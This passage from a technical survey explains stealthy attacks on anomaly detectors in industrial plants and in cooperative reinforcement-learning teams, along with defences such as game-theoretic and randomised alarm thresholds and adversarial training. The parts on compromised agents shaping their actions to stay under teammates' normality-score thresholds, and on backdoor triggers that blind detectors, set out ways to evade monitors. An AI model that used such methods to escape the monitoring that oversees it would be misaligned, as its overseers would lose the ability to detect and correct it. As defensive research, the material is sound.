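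With only 5% of the normal recordings (16 hours for WADI), the black-box attacker still reduced the detection rate to 22% on BATADAL and 24% on WADI. The false readings also evaded two other kinds of neural network detector. In a live trial on the testbed, the detector caught four of five disturbances without concealment and none with it. The attacker in this trial controlled all the sensor readings, which is the most favourable case for concealment.

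In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024) examined how realistic this access is. They point out that most such studies add the attack to recorded data, which assumes an attacker who can read and change data anywhere in the plant, simultaneously and without delay. Some published attacks also require readings that do not exist yet, or changes to readings that the plant has already stored. Others require examples of the plant under attack, and collecting those could itself set off the detector. When Erba and colleagues emulated the network traffic, they found that replaying packets could cause network errors, so the detector received different false readings from those the attacker intended. However, they expected no particular difficulty in carrying out the 2019 attacks, so these practical objections weaken some results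 in this literature but not the main one.

An attacker could also plant a *backdoor* in the detector in advance, a weakness that makes an anomaly look normal when a particular trigger appears in the readings. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) tested detectors with such a backdoor in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, and found that the trigger lowered the detection rate by about 48 percentage points.

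### Learning agents that watch one another

An attack is harder to hide when others can see what the attacker does. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Agents in a cooperative team share one reward, and each learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. An attacker who takes over one agent can lower the team's reward, but the other agents can see what the compromised agent does.

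Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this to build a detector with a conditional baseline. After the team has finished learning, each agent trains a neural network to predict every teammate's next action from its own observations. The network gives a probability for each possible action. The agent then computes a *normality score* for the teammate, in which lower values are more suspicious:

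score = average over recent steps of log(p(action taken) / p(most likely action))

Suppose the network gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. An action's score is the log of the ratio of its probability to the highest one, so the most likely action scores log(1) = 0, the next scores log(0.5) = −0.69 and the least likely scores log(1/6) = −1.79. A normal teammate averages about −0.39. Dividing by the highest probability allows for uncertain predictions, because every action scores 0 when all are equally likely. An agent raises an alarm when a teammate's score falls below a threshold.

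The strongest attacker in the study knows every observer's predictions and thresholds. Kazari and colleagues call an attack *expectedly undetectable* if the victim's average score, over many repetitions, stays at or above every observer's threshold at every step. In the example, suppose the threshold is −0.8 and the least likely action is the one that harms the team. The attacker can take that action up to about 45% of the time (0.8/1.79) and remain expectedly undetectable by taking the most likely action the rest of the time. A normal teammate takes the harmful action only 10% of the time.

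Finding the most damaging attack of this kind is intractable, partly because the score at each step depends on a window of past steps. Kazari and colleagues therefore relaxed the problem. They replaced the separate limits at every step with one limit for each observer on the total of the single-step scores z, in which later steps count for less:

E[z(1) + γz(2) + γ²z(3) + …] ≥ β/(1 − γ)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink, β is the observer's threshold, and E denotes an average over repetitions. If the score stays above β in every window, then its average from the start to any later step is also at least β. The discounted total is a weighted sum of those averages, so it meets the new limit too. Every attack allowed in the original problem is therefore allowed in the relaxed one, so the maximum damage in the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the damage of any expectedly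 undetectable attack.

To solve the relaxed problem, they trained the attacker to maximize the team's loss plus λ times the normality score. A larger λ penalizes the attacker more for looking abnormal. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) also balances an attack's effect against its detectability, for physical systems with known equations.

The bound covers only attacks whose average score stays above the threshold, so an attack with a lower average may still escape detection in some episodes. It also requires the exact solution of the relaxed problem, and training may stop at a less damaging attack. The damage measured in an experiment is then a lower bound on the relaxed maximum and no longer guarantees a ceiling. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which solves a similar problem approximately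 for pedestrian sensors, calls its lower bound on the worst case conservative. For a defender, that bound is optimistic, because a better search could find a more damaging attack.

Kazari and colleagues first tested two attackers who did not try to avoid detection. One chose the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward. The other falsified the victim's observations so that the victim itself chose harmful actions. The teams played two scenarios of the computer game StarCraft II. They also played Tag, in which three agents chase a prey, and Level-Based Foraging, in which five agents collect four food items on an 8-by-8 grid.

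| AUC against | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents | Tag | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| False observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

In the larger StarCraft scenario, where games last up to 150 steps, the observers detected these attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. In Tag, detection took a larger share of the 25-step game. Tag has only five actions, and they are almost equally likely at the start, so even a harmful choice looks ordinary.

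An attacker who knew the detector could avoid it by raising λ, but in the StarCraft scenarios and Tag the team then recovered much of its reward. In Level-Based Foraging, however, Kazari and colleagues trained an attack that did as much damage as the strongest one and was detected only about 20% of the time. This result could not be predicted from the detector's AUC of 0.979 against the version of the attack that did not try to evade it.

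They offer two explanations. The agents' observations may have so little to do with one another that an observer cannot predict what a teammate should do, so harmful actions look plausible. Or the task may require such exact cooperation that a small change in one agent's policy makes the team fail. For example, if two agents must act at the same moment, one can make the attempt fail by acting a step late, even though most of its actions remain normal. The results do not show which explanation is right. Sharing observations would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

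### Continuous actions and a score with a constant mean

The 2023 detector needs a list of possible actions, but a robot sets continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to this case. Each observer's network now predicts a normal distribution for the teammate's action, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much each of the action's d components varies and how they vary together. The score is again the logarithm of the likelihood relative to its highest value, which for a normal distribution becomes:

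z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

If the action a has one component, z is −1/2 times the squared distance from the prediction, measured in standard deviations. If a has d components and the teammate behaves as predicted, rescaling by Σ turns z into −1/2 times a sum of d squared standard normal variables. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so z has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2.

These values hold in every situation, even though the predictions change from step to step. The 2023 score's average under normal conditions, however, depends on how spread out the predicted probabilities are. With a constant mean, the detector can look for attacks by using CUSUM to detect a change in the average score in either direction.

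For a single action component, the score normally has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. An action two standard deviations from the prediction scores −2, which is 2.1 standard deviations below the mean score. An attacker who always takes exactly the predicted action scores 0, which is 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a reference value of 0.5, the high-side total then grows by 0.2 per step, so an agent that is too predictable also eventually raises an alarm.

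The formula assumes that the actions follow the predicted normal distribution. In the experiments, the average normal scores were close to the theoretical ones, at −2.01 against −2 with four components and −4.44 against −4.5 with nine. A teammate that chooses between two quite different actions would fit this assumption poorly, because a normal distribution has only one peak.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector against five attackers in four simulated tasks. Five walking robots carry a package in Multiwalker, three predators hunt a prey in Tag, four agents chase another in World Comm, and ten pistons move a ball in Pistonball. The "strongest" attacker minimises the team's reward and ignores detection. The random attacker chooses actions uniformly. The gradient attacker shifts the victim's normal actions slightly in a harmful direction. Two adaptive attackers see the normality scores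 and are penalised for abnormal ones, the cautious attacker more heavily.

Each cell in the attack rows gives the AUC, followed by the loss of team reward as a percentage of the loss under the strongest attack.

| | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without attack | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| Reward under strongest attack | −107.6 | 64.9 | 26.7 | 83.1 |
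| Strongest | 0.996; 100% | 0.993; 100% | 0.995; 100% | 0.999; 100% |
| Adaptive | 0.929; 89% | 0.988; 99% | 0.992; 90% | 0.907; 91% |
| Cautious adaptive | 0.954; 81% | 0.968; 88% | 0.912; 69% | 0.876; 61% |
| Random | 0.995; 66% | 0.843; 91% | 0.677; 66% | 0.997; 18% |
| Gradient | 0.674; 32% | 0.653; 31% | 0.884; 27% | 0.581; 9% |

In all four tasks, the detector almost always scored the strongest attack as more anomalous than normal behaviour. Its performance depended on modelling how the components of an action vary together. When Kazari and colleagues treated the components as independent, the AUC against the random attacker in Tag fell from 0.84 to 0.53, close to chance. Performance also depended on tuning. In Multiwalker, raising the CUSUM reference value from 0.5 to 1 reduced the AUC against the random attacker from 0.99 to 0.55.

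Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can remain even partly undetected. The Pistonball results support this, since the gradient attack there was hard to detect and did little damage. The World Comm results do not, because random actions cut the team's reward by about a fifth, from 37.6 to 30.4, yet the AUC was only 0.677. Kazari and colleagues describe this loss as negligible, although it was two thirds of the loss caused by the strongest attack. They suggest that the victim's normal policy resembles random behaviour, which would explain the low AUC but does not make the damage smaller.

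The World Comm result also casts doubt on how well the adaptive attackers were trained. The cautious attacker did about as much damage as random actions but was much easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.912. An attacker who knew the detector would have done better by choosing actions at random, so the training had not found the best stealthy attack. In Multiwalker, the higher penalty for abnormality made the attack weaker and easier to detect.

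One possible reason is that the penalty doesn't match the detector. The penalty grows with every departure of the score from its mean, so it also punishes fluctuations that a normal agent shows, while CUSUM responds mainly to departures that persist. An attack designed directly around CUSUM's two running totals might therefore do more damage at the same detection rate. The high AUCs apply to the attacks that the researchers trained, and a more capable attacker could fare better.

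### When an undetected attack must be weak

The claim that undetected attacks do little harm holds under some conditions. In the chain, every shift in unit 3 comes from residuals that the detector scores, and the damage is proportional to their size, so limiting the residuals limits the damage. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) makes a similar distinction for linear control systems. A system is *invulnerable* if the effect of every stealthy attack stays within one fixed limit, and *vulnerable* if stealthy attacks can exceed any limit. Even an invulnerable system may suffer serious damage, because the limit can be higher than the plant can tolerate.

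An attack also becomes easier to detect the longer it lasts. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) defines stealth without reference to a particular detector, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the distribution of readings under attack differs from the normal one. If the divergence is zero, no detector can distinguish the two. For independent, normally distributed residuals whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2 per reading. Halving the shift halves the damage in the chain but cuts the divergence per reading to a quarter, so the detector needs about four times as many readings to reach the same confidence. An attacker can therefore stay hidden for a long time by accepting a small effect, and the total damage depends on whether small effects add up.

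### When a small deviation does great harm

An attacker can do damage out of proportion to the anomaly score by pushing in a direction the detector does not check. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a *visibility margin*, the least evidence an attacker must reveal to the detector per unit of harm. In the chain, with harm measured at unit 3, an attacker must produce a residual of 10 standard deviations per unit of harm when acting through unit 2, but only 2.5 through unit 1. A margin of zero means that, for small changes, the attacker can do harm without moving the residual.

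Chebolu and colleagues tested the idea on records from a hydraulic rig with 17 measurement channels. Separate models estimated the condition of the cooler, a valve, the pump and the accumulator from the readings, and the attacker wanted a worn part to appear healthier than it was. A detector based on principal component analysis flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But when they paired each of the four targets with combinations of one to four channels, the margin was zero in 64.7% of cases.

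The harm also depended on which model the attacker targeted. Against the same detector, an attacker who altered the same temperature and vibration channels could move the accumulator model's output about 160 times as far as the cooler model's. A single figure for the detector's sensitivity would not show this difference.

The margin describes small changes, and larger ones can still raise alarms. Full-sized attacks based on it, limited to one or two channels, raised alarms in about half of cases, compared with 98% for attacks designed to cause harm without accounting for the detector. The calculation is therefore better for finding possible weak points than for predicting whether a particular attack will succeed. It can also be used to identify which extra check is worth adding. In a second test, on crop yields, 6 of the 31 combinations of data sources allowed harm that the detector could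 not pick up. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced this number to 2, and another on the area planted reduced it to 0.

Feedback can make the harm grow without limit. In a plant where any deviation grows by 20% per interval unless a controller corrects it, an attacker can subtract from the sensor reading an offset that starts at 0.01 and grows at the same rate. The controller keeps the reported value near its target, but the real value moves away by the size of the offset. After 50 intervals it is off by 0.01 × 1.2⁵⁰, or about 91. The reported values still look normal because they follow the same equation as those of a healthy plant that began 0.01 away from its usual state, a difference the controller soon removes.

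Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, proved a general version of this result for an attacker who controls all the sensors. The system is vulnerable if the plant is unstable by itself and the controller makes it stable. They count an attack as stealthy only if no detector of any kind can do better than a random guess. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) also contains a theorem that, under these conditions, the attacker can make the deviation arbitrarily large while keeping the chance of detection arbitrarily close to that of guessing.

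If the deviations in the example shrank by 10% per interval instead, an offset that followed the plant's dynamics would shrink too, and the attack would fade. Khazraei and Pajic cite earlier proofs that when a linear system has bounded noise and every sensor is compromised, stealthy attacks with a large impact exist if and only if the plant is unstable.

For nonlinear plants, the strongest version of the attack requires perfect knowledge of the plant's equations, its current state and the controller's commands. If the attacker knows the state imperfectly, how stealthy the attack is depends on how accurate that knowledge is. For linear plants, the attacker needs only the equations that describe how the state evolves and how the sensors measure it.

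A lower threshold does not stop such an attack, because the reported values are almost exactly those of a healthy plant. The operator needs a measurement that the attacker cannot falsify. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent concealment at the plant level, but would impair normal operation.

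## Choosing alarm thresholds as a game against the attacker

When damage depends on how far an attacker can push the residuals, as in the chain, the operator can limit the damage through the choice of thresholds. One approach is to work out the attacker's best response to each possible threshold before choosing one. This adapts only the alarm rule to the attacker. The model of normal behaviour stays fixed, so unit 2's detector still predicts 0.8 times unit 1. Retraining the model against attacks is a separate method.

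### The cost of a lower threshold

Unit 2's residual has a standard deviation of 0.2, so each threshold leaves a stealthy attacker a known amount of room.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Largest hidden shift in unit 2 | Normal readings that raise an alarm | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.27% | about 8 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.24% | about 36 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.55% | about 131 |

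Lowering the alarm threshold from 3 to 2 standard deviations cuts the hidden shift by a third but produces about 17 times as many false alarms. The first 0.1 of that reduction adds 28 false alarms a day, and the second 0.1 adds 95.

To choose a threshold, the operator has to measure the harm from hidden attacks and from false alarms in the same unit. Suppose each standard deviation of hidden shift does as much harm in a day as 100 false alarms. The total daily loss is then equivalent to about 308 false alarms at a threshold of 3, 286 at 2.5 and 331 at 2, so 2.5 is the best of the three.

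This is a small *Stackelberg game*. In the definition given by *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026), a leader commits to an action, and a follower observes it and then responds. Here the operator leads by committing to a threshold η, and the attacker replies with the most damaging stealthy attack, a*(η). The operator therefore solves:

minimise over η: C × F(η) + D(a*(η))

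F(η) is the number of false alarms, C is the cost of each and D is the damage. Unlike some Stackelberg games, this one needs no rule for which of several equally good replies the follower picks, because attacks that do equal damage are equally bad for the operator.

### Shifting sensitivity between sensors

In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) applied this idea to a plant with many sensors. Their detector predicts each sensor's reading from other sensors and has a separate threshold for each residual. For the predictions, they tried linear regression, a neural network and an ensemble that averages the two.

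The attacker knows the whole system, can falsify a limited number of sensors and wants a critical sensor to read as low or as high as possible. If a reactor's temperature sensor reads too low, for example, the controller heats a reactor that is already hot. The attacker must keep every residual within its threshold, even at sensors they have not touched, because a false reading changes the predictions for other sensors. In the chain, with a threshold of 3, changing unit 1's reported value by more than 0.75 moves the prediction for unit 2 by more than 0.6, so the attacker must falsify unit 2 as well.

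Finding the best attack of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of sensors. Ghafouri and colleagues proved this by showing that a fast method could also find a large set of points in a network with no two directly linked, which is already known to be a hard problem. In their construction, each point becomes a sensor, and the attacker can raise the critical reading to the required level only by falsifying sensors that form such a set.

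The proof gives operators little protection, because it relies on specially built predictors and concerns the hardest cases. For linear regression, the attacker can write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program with an on/off variable for each sensor. Ghafouri and colleagues solved this program for a simulated plant. For a neural network, their algorithm approximates the network with a linear model near the current readings and solves the simpler problem for a small change in those readings. It then checks the result against the actual network. If the change would raise an alarm, the algorithm halves the step and tries again. The attack it finds is locally optimal, but a better one may exist.

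The operator's aim is to reduce the damage of the worst attack without letting false alarms rise more than a set amount above the baseline. The algorithm for choosing thresholds works as follows:

1. Start from thresholds that give the target number of false alarms.
2. Compute the best stealthy attack on each critical sensor.
3. Slightly lower the threshold of the sensor where the attack does most harm.
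4. Raise the threshold where the attack does least harm, by enough to cancel the extra false alarms.
5. Recompute the attacks and repeat until the worst one stops getting weaker.

Suppose the attacker can control only one unit in the chain, and damage is again the shift in unit 3. When all thresholds are 3, an attack through unit 1 does the most damage and an attack through unit 2 does the least, so the algorithm tightens the threshold on unit 1 and loosens the one on unit 2.

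| | Threshold, unit 1 | Threshold, unit 2 | Threshold, unit 3 | False alarm rates, summed | Worst hidden shift in unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.81% | 1.20 |
| After one step | 2.9 | 3.14 | 3 | 0.81% | 1.16 |
| After two steps | 2.8 | 3.62 | 3 | 0.81% | 1.12 |

The best possible result with the same total number of false alarms is about 1.06, with thresholds of roughly 2.65, 10.6 and 5.3. An attack through any of the three units then does the same damage, and nearly all the false alarms come from unit 1. This is a gain of 12%, but an ordinary fault in unit 2 would have to exceed ten standard deviations to raise an alarm. *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection* (Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) addresses this kind of problem by including the losses from random faults in the operator's calculation.

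The 2018 algorithm is a heuristic and can stop at a local optimum. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) solves a related game exactly for linear systems with bounded disturbances. The defender chooses a safe region that the system should not leave, and the attacker responds after seeing this choice. The attacker only has to consider a finite list of extreme attacks, so the defender can find the best region by solving a finite number of linear programs.

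### Results on a simulated chemical plant

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their method on the Tennessee-Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 control variables. Its safety limits apply to five critical sensors, which measure the reactor's pressure, temperature and level, and the levels in two later vessels, the separator and the stripper. For each critical sensor, they trained a detector on 20 simulated 72-hour runs to predict the sensor's reading from the 36 non-critical measurements and nine control inputs. In one demonstration, a sensor attack drove the reactor's pressure above its safety limit of 3,000 kPa after two hours.

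The neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear regression, but they and the ensembles tended to be more vulnerable to stealthy attacks, often significantly so. A likely reason is that accuracy is measured only on combinations of readings that occur in normal operation, while an attacker can search for other combinations where the network's prediction is wrong in a way that helps the attack. The true gap in vulnerability may be wider than measured, since the search for attacks on neural networks finds only local optima.

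Ghafouri and colleagues ran the threshold algorithm only with linear regression, starting from thresholds meant to give an hour between false alarms. At first the stripper's level was the most exposed reading and the reactor's temperature the least, so the algorithm lowered the level's threshold and raised the temperature's. After repeated adjustments, the worst attack did significantly less damage, with no increase in total false alarms. The method remains untested on neural networks, which were often easier to exploit.

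### Thresholds that vary over the day

The harm an attack can do may also depend on when it happens. In a water network, for instance, a disruption matters more when demand is high. In their 2016 study, Ghafouri and colleagues modelled an attacker who chooses when to start and continues until the detector raises an alarm. This attacker does not stay hidden indefinitely, and the threshold determines how long detection takes. Over T hours, the operator loses:

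C × F × T + the sum of D(k) from the start of the attack to its detection

Here F is the probability of a false alarm in any hour and D(k) is the damage in hour k. If the threshold is constant, the defender can find its best value by trying every possible detection delay against every starting time.

The study compared this with a threshold that can change from hour to hour, using the daily demand pattern of a water network. Damage was proportional to demand, and the penalty was 8 for each false alarm and 10 for each change of threshold.

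| | Best constant threshold | Best time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay at the chosen threshold | 6 hours | 23 hours (hours 1–11), 1 hour (hours 12–15), 3 hours (hours 17–23) |
| Damage from the best attack | 99 | 39 |
| Cost of false alarms and threshold changes | 82.86 | 99.88 |
| Total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 |

The varying threshold reduced the total loss by 24%. All of the reduction came from lower damage, as the combined cost of false alarms and threshold changes rose. The advantage shrinks as threshold changes become more expensive, and a constant threshold is best when each change costs 45 or more. The detector in this example is poor, since the costs imply a false alarm in about 43% of hours under the constant threshold. The figures therefore illustrate the method but give little indication of what a real water company would save.

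To find the best schedule, the algorithm sets a cap on damage and works backwards from the last interval to find the thresholds that add the least loss while keeping the damage from every attack below the cap. It repeats this for each cap that could matter and picks the schedule with the lowest total loss. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the number of intervals. A day of hourly intervals takes about 190 million steps, but a day of 30-second intervals takes roughly 6 × 10²⁰, so an operator would have to set thresholds for blocks longer than 30 seconds.

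### Thresholds that the attacker cannot predict

An attacker can learn a fixed schedule of thresholds and plan around it. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues proposed switching between thresholds at random. Their attacker knows the possible thresholds and can work out how often the operator uses each, but doesn't know which one is in use. The operator doesn't know which part of the plant the attacker wants to damage, so they assign a probability to each possible target.

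Neither player sees the other's move, so the solution is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* rather than a Stackelberg equilibrium. At this equilibrium, neither side can expect to do better by changing only its own strategy, given the operator's beliefs about the attacker's aim.

In the chain, switching between thresholds can reduce false alarms without increasing the attacker's average gain. Suppose the operator sets unit 2's threshold at 3 standard deviations two thirds of the time and at 2 the rest of the time. The attacker can shift unit 2 by 0.4 and always stay hidden, or by 0.6 and stay hidden two thirds of the time. If an attack that raises an alarm gains nothing, either choice gains the attacker 0.4 on average. A constant threshold of 2 would hold the attacker to the same gain, but false alarms would average about 131 a day instead of 49.

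The benefit depends on stopping the attack before it does harm. If an attack that raises an alarm still does half its damage, the larger shift is worth 0.5. Umsonst and colleagues assume that the attacker gains nothing after detection, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption that mostly favours the defender. They argue that operators of critical infrastructure must react quickly, and that an attacker who has invested in gaining access will want to keep it. They also assume that each attack ends before the next switch.

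Switching between thresholds is worthwhile only if attacks are harmful enough. An operator who moves from the second-highest threshold to the highest avoids some false alarms. If the benefit of avoiding them exceeds the expected damage from the worst hidden attack at the highest threshold, the operator should use the highest threshold all the time.

Umsonst and colleagues computed the best switching probabilities for a simulated process with four water tanks, where the attacker may target the level in any one tank. The columns show the average number of time steps between false alarms at each of six thresholds.

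| Likely target | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tanks equally | 0% | 0% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| Tanks 1 and 2 in 98% of cases | 0% | 33% | 17% | 10% | 7% | 33% |

The operator often uses the highest threshold because, in this example, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only a fixed amount to the damage a hidden attack can do. Attacks on tanks 1 and 2 do more harm, so when they are likely, the operator uses a stricter threshold a third of the time. Allowing a 60% chance that there was no attacker did not change the first row. The probabilities in that row depend on how much damage each threshold permits relative to the others, but if an attack were unlikely enough, the operator would not use the stricter thresholds.

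### If the damage estimate is wrong

All these calculations need an estimate of the damage each attack would do. The best value for a single threshold is fairly insensitive to this estimate. If the operator of unit 2 doubles the estimated harm per standard deviation from 50 to 100 false alarms a day, the best threshold falls only from about 2.8 to 2.5.

Mistakes about where or when attacks do most harm are more serious, because the methods loosen thresholds at other places and times to compensate. In the water example, an attack that begins early in the morning can go unnoticed until hour 12. This delay is sensible only if such an attack does little harm, but some contaminants may do more harm than estimates based on hourly demand would predict.

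An alternative is to limit how far an attacker can mislead the controller, without specifying the attack or the damage. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) does this for a controller that estimates the plant's state from its sensors. Its bound on the estimation error under a hidden attack has one part due to ordinary disturbances and another proportional to the alarm threshold. The paper compares this bound with the one for normal operation, which a cautious controller already allows for in its safety margin.

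If the threshold is high enough to rule out false alarms, the bound under attack is never smaller than the normal one and is usually larger. The operator therefore usually has to accept some false alarms to guarantee that the existing margin also covers hidden attacks. This remedy works only if the plant is stable by itself or has a local controller that stabilises it.

### If the attacker knows less, or can do more

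The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker knows the thresholds exactly. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) makes the same assumption for computer networks, citing the reconnaissance that attackers carry out beforehand. An attacker who knows less cannot do more hidden damage than one who knows the thresholds exactly, so the calculated limit on damage still holds, but the operator may be accepting more false alarms than necessary.

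*Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the attacker sees the defender's choice. The attacker instead works it out by reasoning a limited number of steps ahead, and the defender may misjudge how many.

Underestimating the attacker's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating their knowledge. The limit no longer holds if the attacker controls more sensors than the model allows, or if the operator's own search misses the best attack, which can happen with a neural network. It also does not cover an attacker who does not mind being detected and can do enough damage before anyone responds.

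### If the false alarm estimate is wrong

The false alarm rates for the chain assume normally distributed noise. If unit 2's residuals follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, a threshold of 3 standard deviations produces false alarms in 1.4% of readings, or about 41 a day instead of 8.

*Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019) gives a threshold that keeps false alarms below the target rate for any distribution with a given mean and variance. For a single residual and a target rate A, the threshold is 1/√A standard deviations. However, this threshold lets a stealthy attacker manipulate the system much more without raising an alarm. In *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection*, Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) found that the operator can tighten the threshold by using more information about the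 distribution, such as its fourth moment, which reflects how heavy the tails are. The table applies these ideas to unit 2 with a target of 0.27%. Its middle row uses Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities.

| What the operator knows about the noise | Threshold (standard deviations) | Largest hidden shift in unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is normally distributed | 3 | 0.6 |
| Mean, variance and a fourth moment equal to that of a normal distribution | 5.3 | 1.1 |
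| Mean and variance only | 19.2 | 3.8 |

An operator can also estimate the threshold directly from normal readings. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021) gives ways to calculate the number of readings needed, whatever their distribution. The rarer the false alarms, the more data the operator needs. Estimating a false alarm rate of 4.55% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 8,000 independent readings, or about three days at one reading every 30 seconds. Estimating a rate of 0.27% equally well takes about seven weeks.

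This is a particular problem for the 2018 algorithm because it raises some thresholds to levels that normal readings hardly ever reach. After two steps in the chain, unit 2 has a threshold of 3.62 and a false alarm rate of 0.029%. Estimating that rate equally well would take about 15 months, and normal behaviour may drift in that time.

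## Training the detector on attacks that adapt to it

*Adversarial training* changes the model of normal behaviour by fitting it to attacks that a simulated attacker designs against it. Choosing thresholds against an attacker does not correct the model's errors, so the attacker can still exploit them.

### The training loop

1. Fit the detector to normal data.
2. Search for the attack that gains the attacker most against the current detector.
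3. Adjust the detector so that it is more likely to raise an alarm on that attack, while keeping false alarms within a limit.
4. Search again, because the attacker's best choice has probably changed, and repeat until the attacker's best gain stops falling.

The loop tries to solve a min-max problem:

minimise over detectors c: the maximum over attacks a of R(a) × (1 − P(alarm | a)), subject to P(alarm | normal) ≤ φ

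R(a) is what the attacker gains from attack a if nobody detects it, and φ is the highest false alarm rate the operator will accept. Without this limit, the best detector would always raise an alarm.

Training on a fixed list of known attacks leaves out adversarial training's repeated search for attacks that evade the detector. If every attacker on the list uploads 500 MB an hour, the detector may learn to flag uploads of about that size and miss an attacker who sends 300 MB. Adversarial training would find the 300 MB attack in the next round. Adding random noise to the training data doesn't target the detector's weak points either. With dozens of measurements, random changes will mostly miss the few combinations that lower the score.

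### A detector for data hidden in DNS queries

Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up the network address for a name. An attacker inside a network can smuggle data out by encoding it in the names a computer looks up. In *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020) trained a detector against an attacker who does this and knows how the detector works. The detector's only input is the total of the attacker's and ordinary users' queries. The attacker knows how users typically behave, but not what they will do in the next few seconds.

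If the detector could see the attacker's action separately, the problem would have an exact solution. To hold the attacker's expected gain to a value V, the detector flags each action with probability

c(a) = max(1 − V/R(a), 0)

If V is 50, the detector flags half of the actions worth 100 and three quarters of those worth 200. The attacker expects to gain 50 from either kind of action, so neither is better. The detector can ignore actions worth 50 or less.

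The false alarm limit determines how low V can go. Suppose 8% of normal events look like actions worth 100, 1% look like actions worth 200, and the rest look like actions worth less than 40. With V at 50, the false alarm rate is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.75 = 4.75%. With V at 40, it is 5.6%. If the limit is 5%, the best V is about 47. The algorithm finds this value by repeatedly testing the midpoint of a range and keeping the half that contains the answer.

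This formula no longer works when the attacker's queries mix with other people's. Petrova and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to output the probability of an alarm. In each round, the algorithm samples several hundred possible attacks, improves each one in small steps and keeps the best. It then adjusts the network to reduce

−E[log c(f)] + λ(F − φ)

Here f is the mixture of the attack and ordinary traffic, E averages over that traffic, and F is the current false alarm rate. The first term falls as alarms on the attack become more likely. The weight λ rises while F is above the limit, so false alarms get more weight until the rate drops back to the limit.

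During training, the attacker's gain and the false alarm rate kept moving in opposite directions. Petrova and colleagues saved the intermediate networks and built a final detector that chooses randomly between two of them for each decision. Suppose one network limits the attacker's gain to 50 with 7% false alarms, and the other limits it to 70 with 4%. Using the first network for a third of the decisions gives 5% false alarms. An attacker who doesn't know which network is in use can expect to gain at most the weighted average of the two limits, about 63.

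The experiment tested the method on 20,000 real DNS queries, grouped by domain over 20-second intervals. For each group, the detector used the total length of the queries, their total entropy (how unpredictable the characters are) and the number of special symbols. The attacker's gain was length times entropy, a stand-in for the amount of data smuggled out. The false alarm limit was 5%. The table shows the best attack found against each detector, with a detection probability calculated from the two gains.

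| Detector | Gain if undetected | Probability of detection | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 147 | 60% | 59 |
| PCA | 167 | 49% | 86 |
| Isolation forest | 218 | 60% | 87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 188 | 54% | 87 |
| Cluster-based local outlier factor | 232 | 43% | 131 |

The attacker's expected gain was 46% higher against PCA, the best of the classical detectors, than against the trained network. Petrova and colleagues round this to 50% and describe it as extra data smuggled out. The isolation forest caught its attacker as often as the trained network did, but that attacker could attempt about 50% more.

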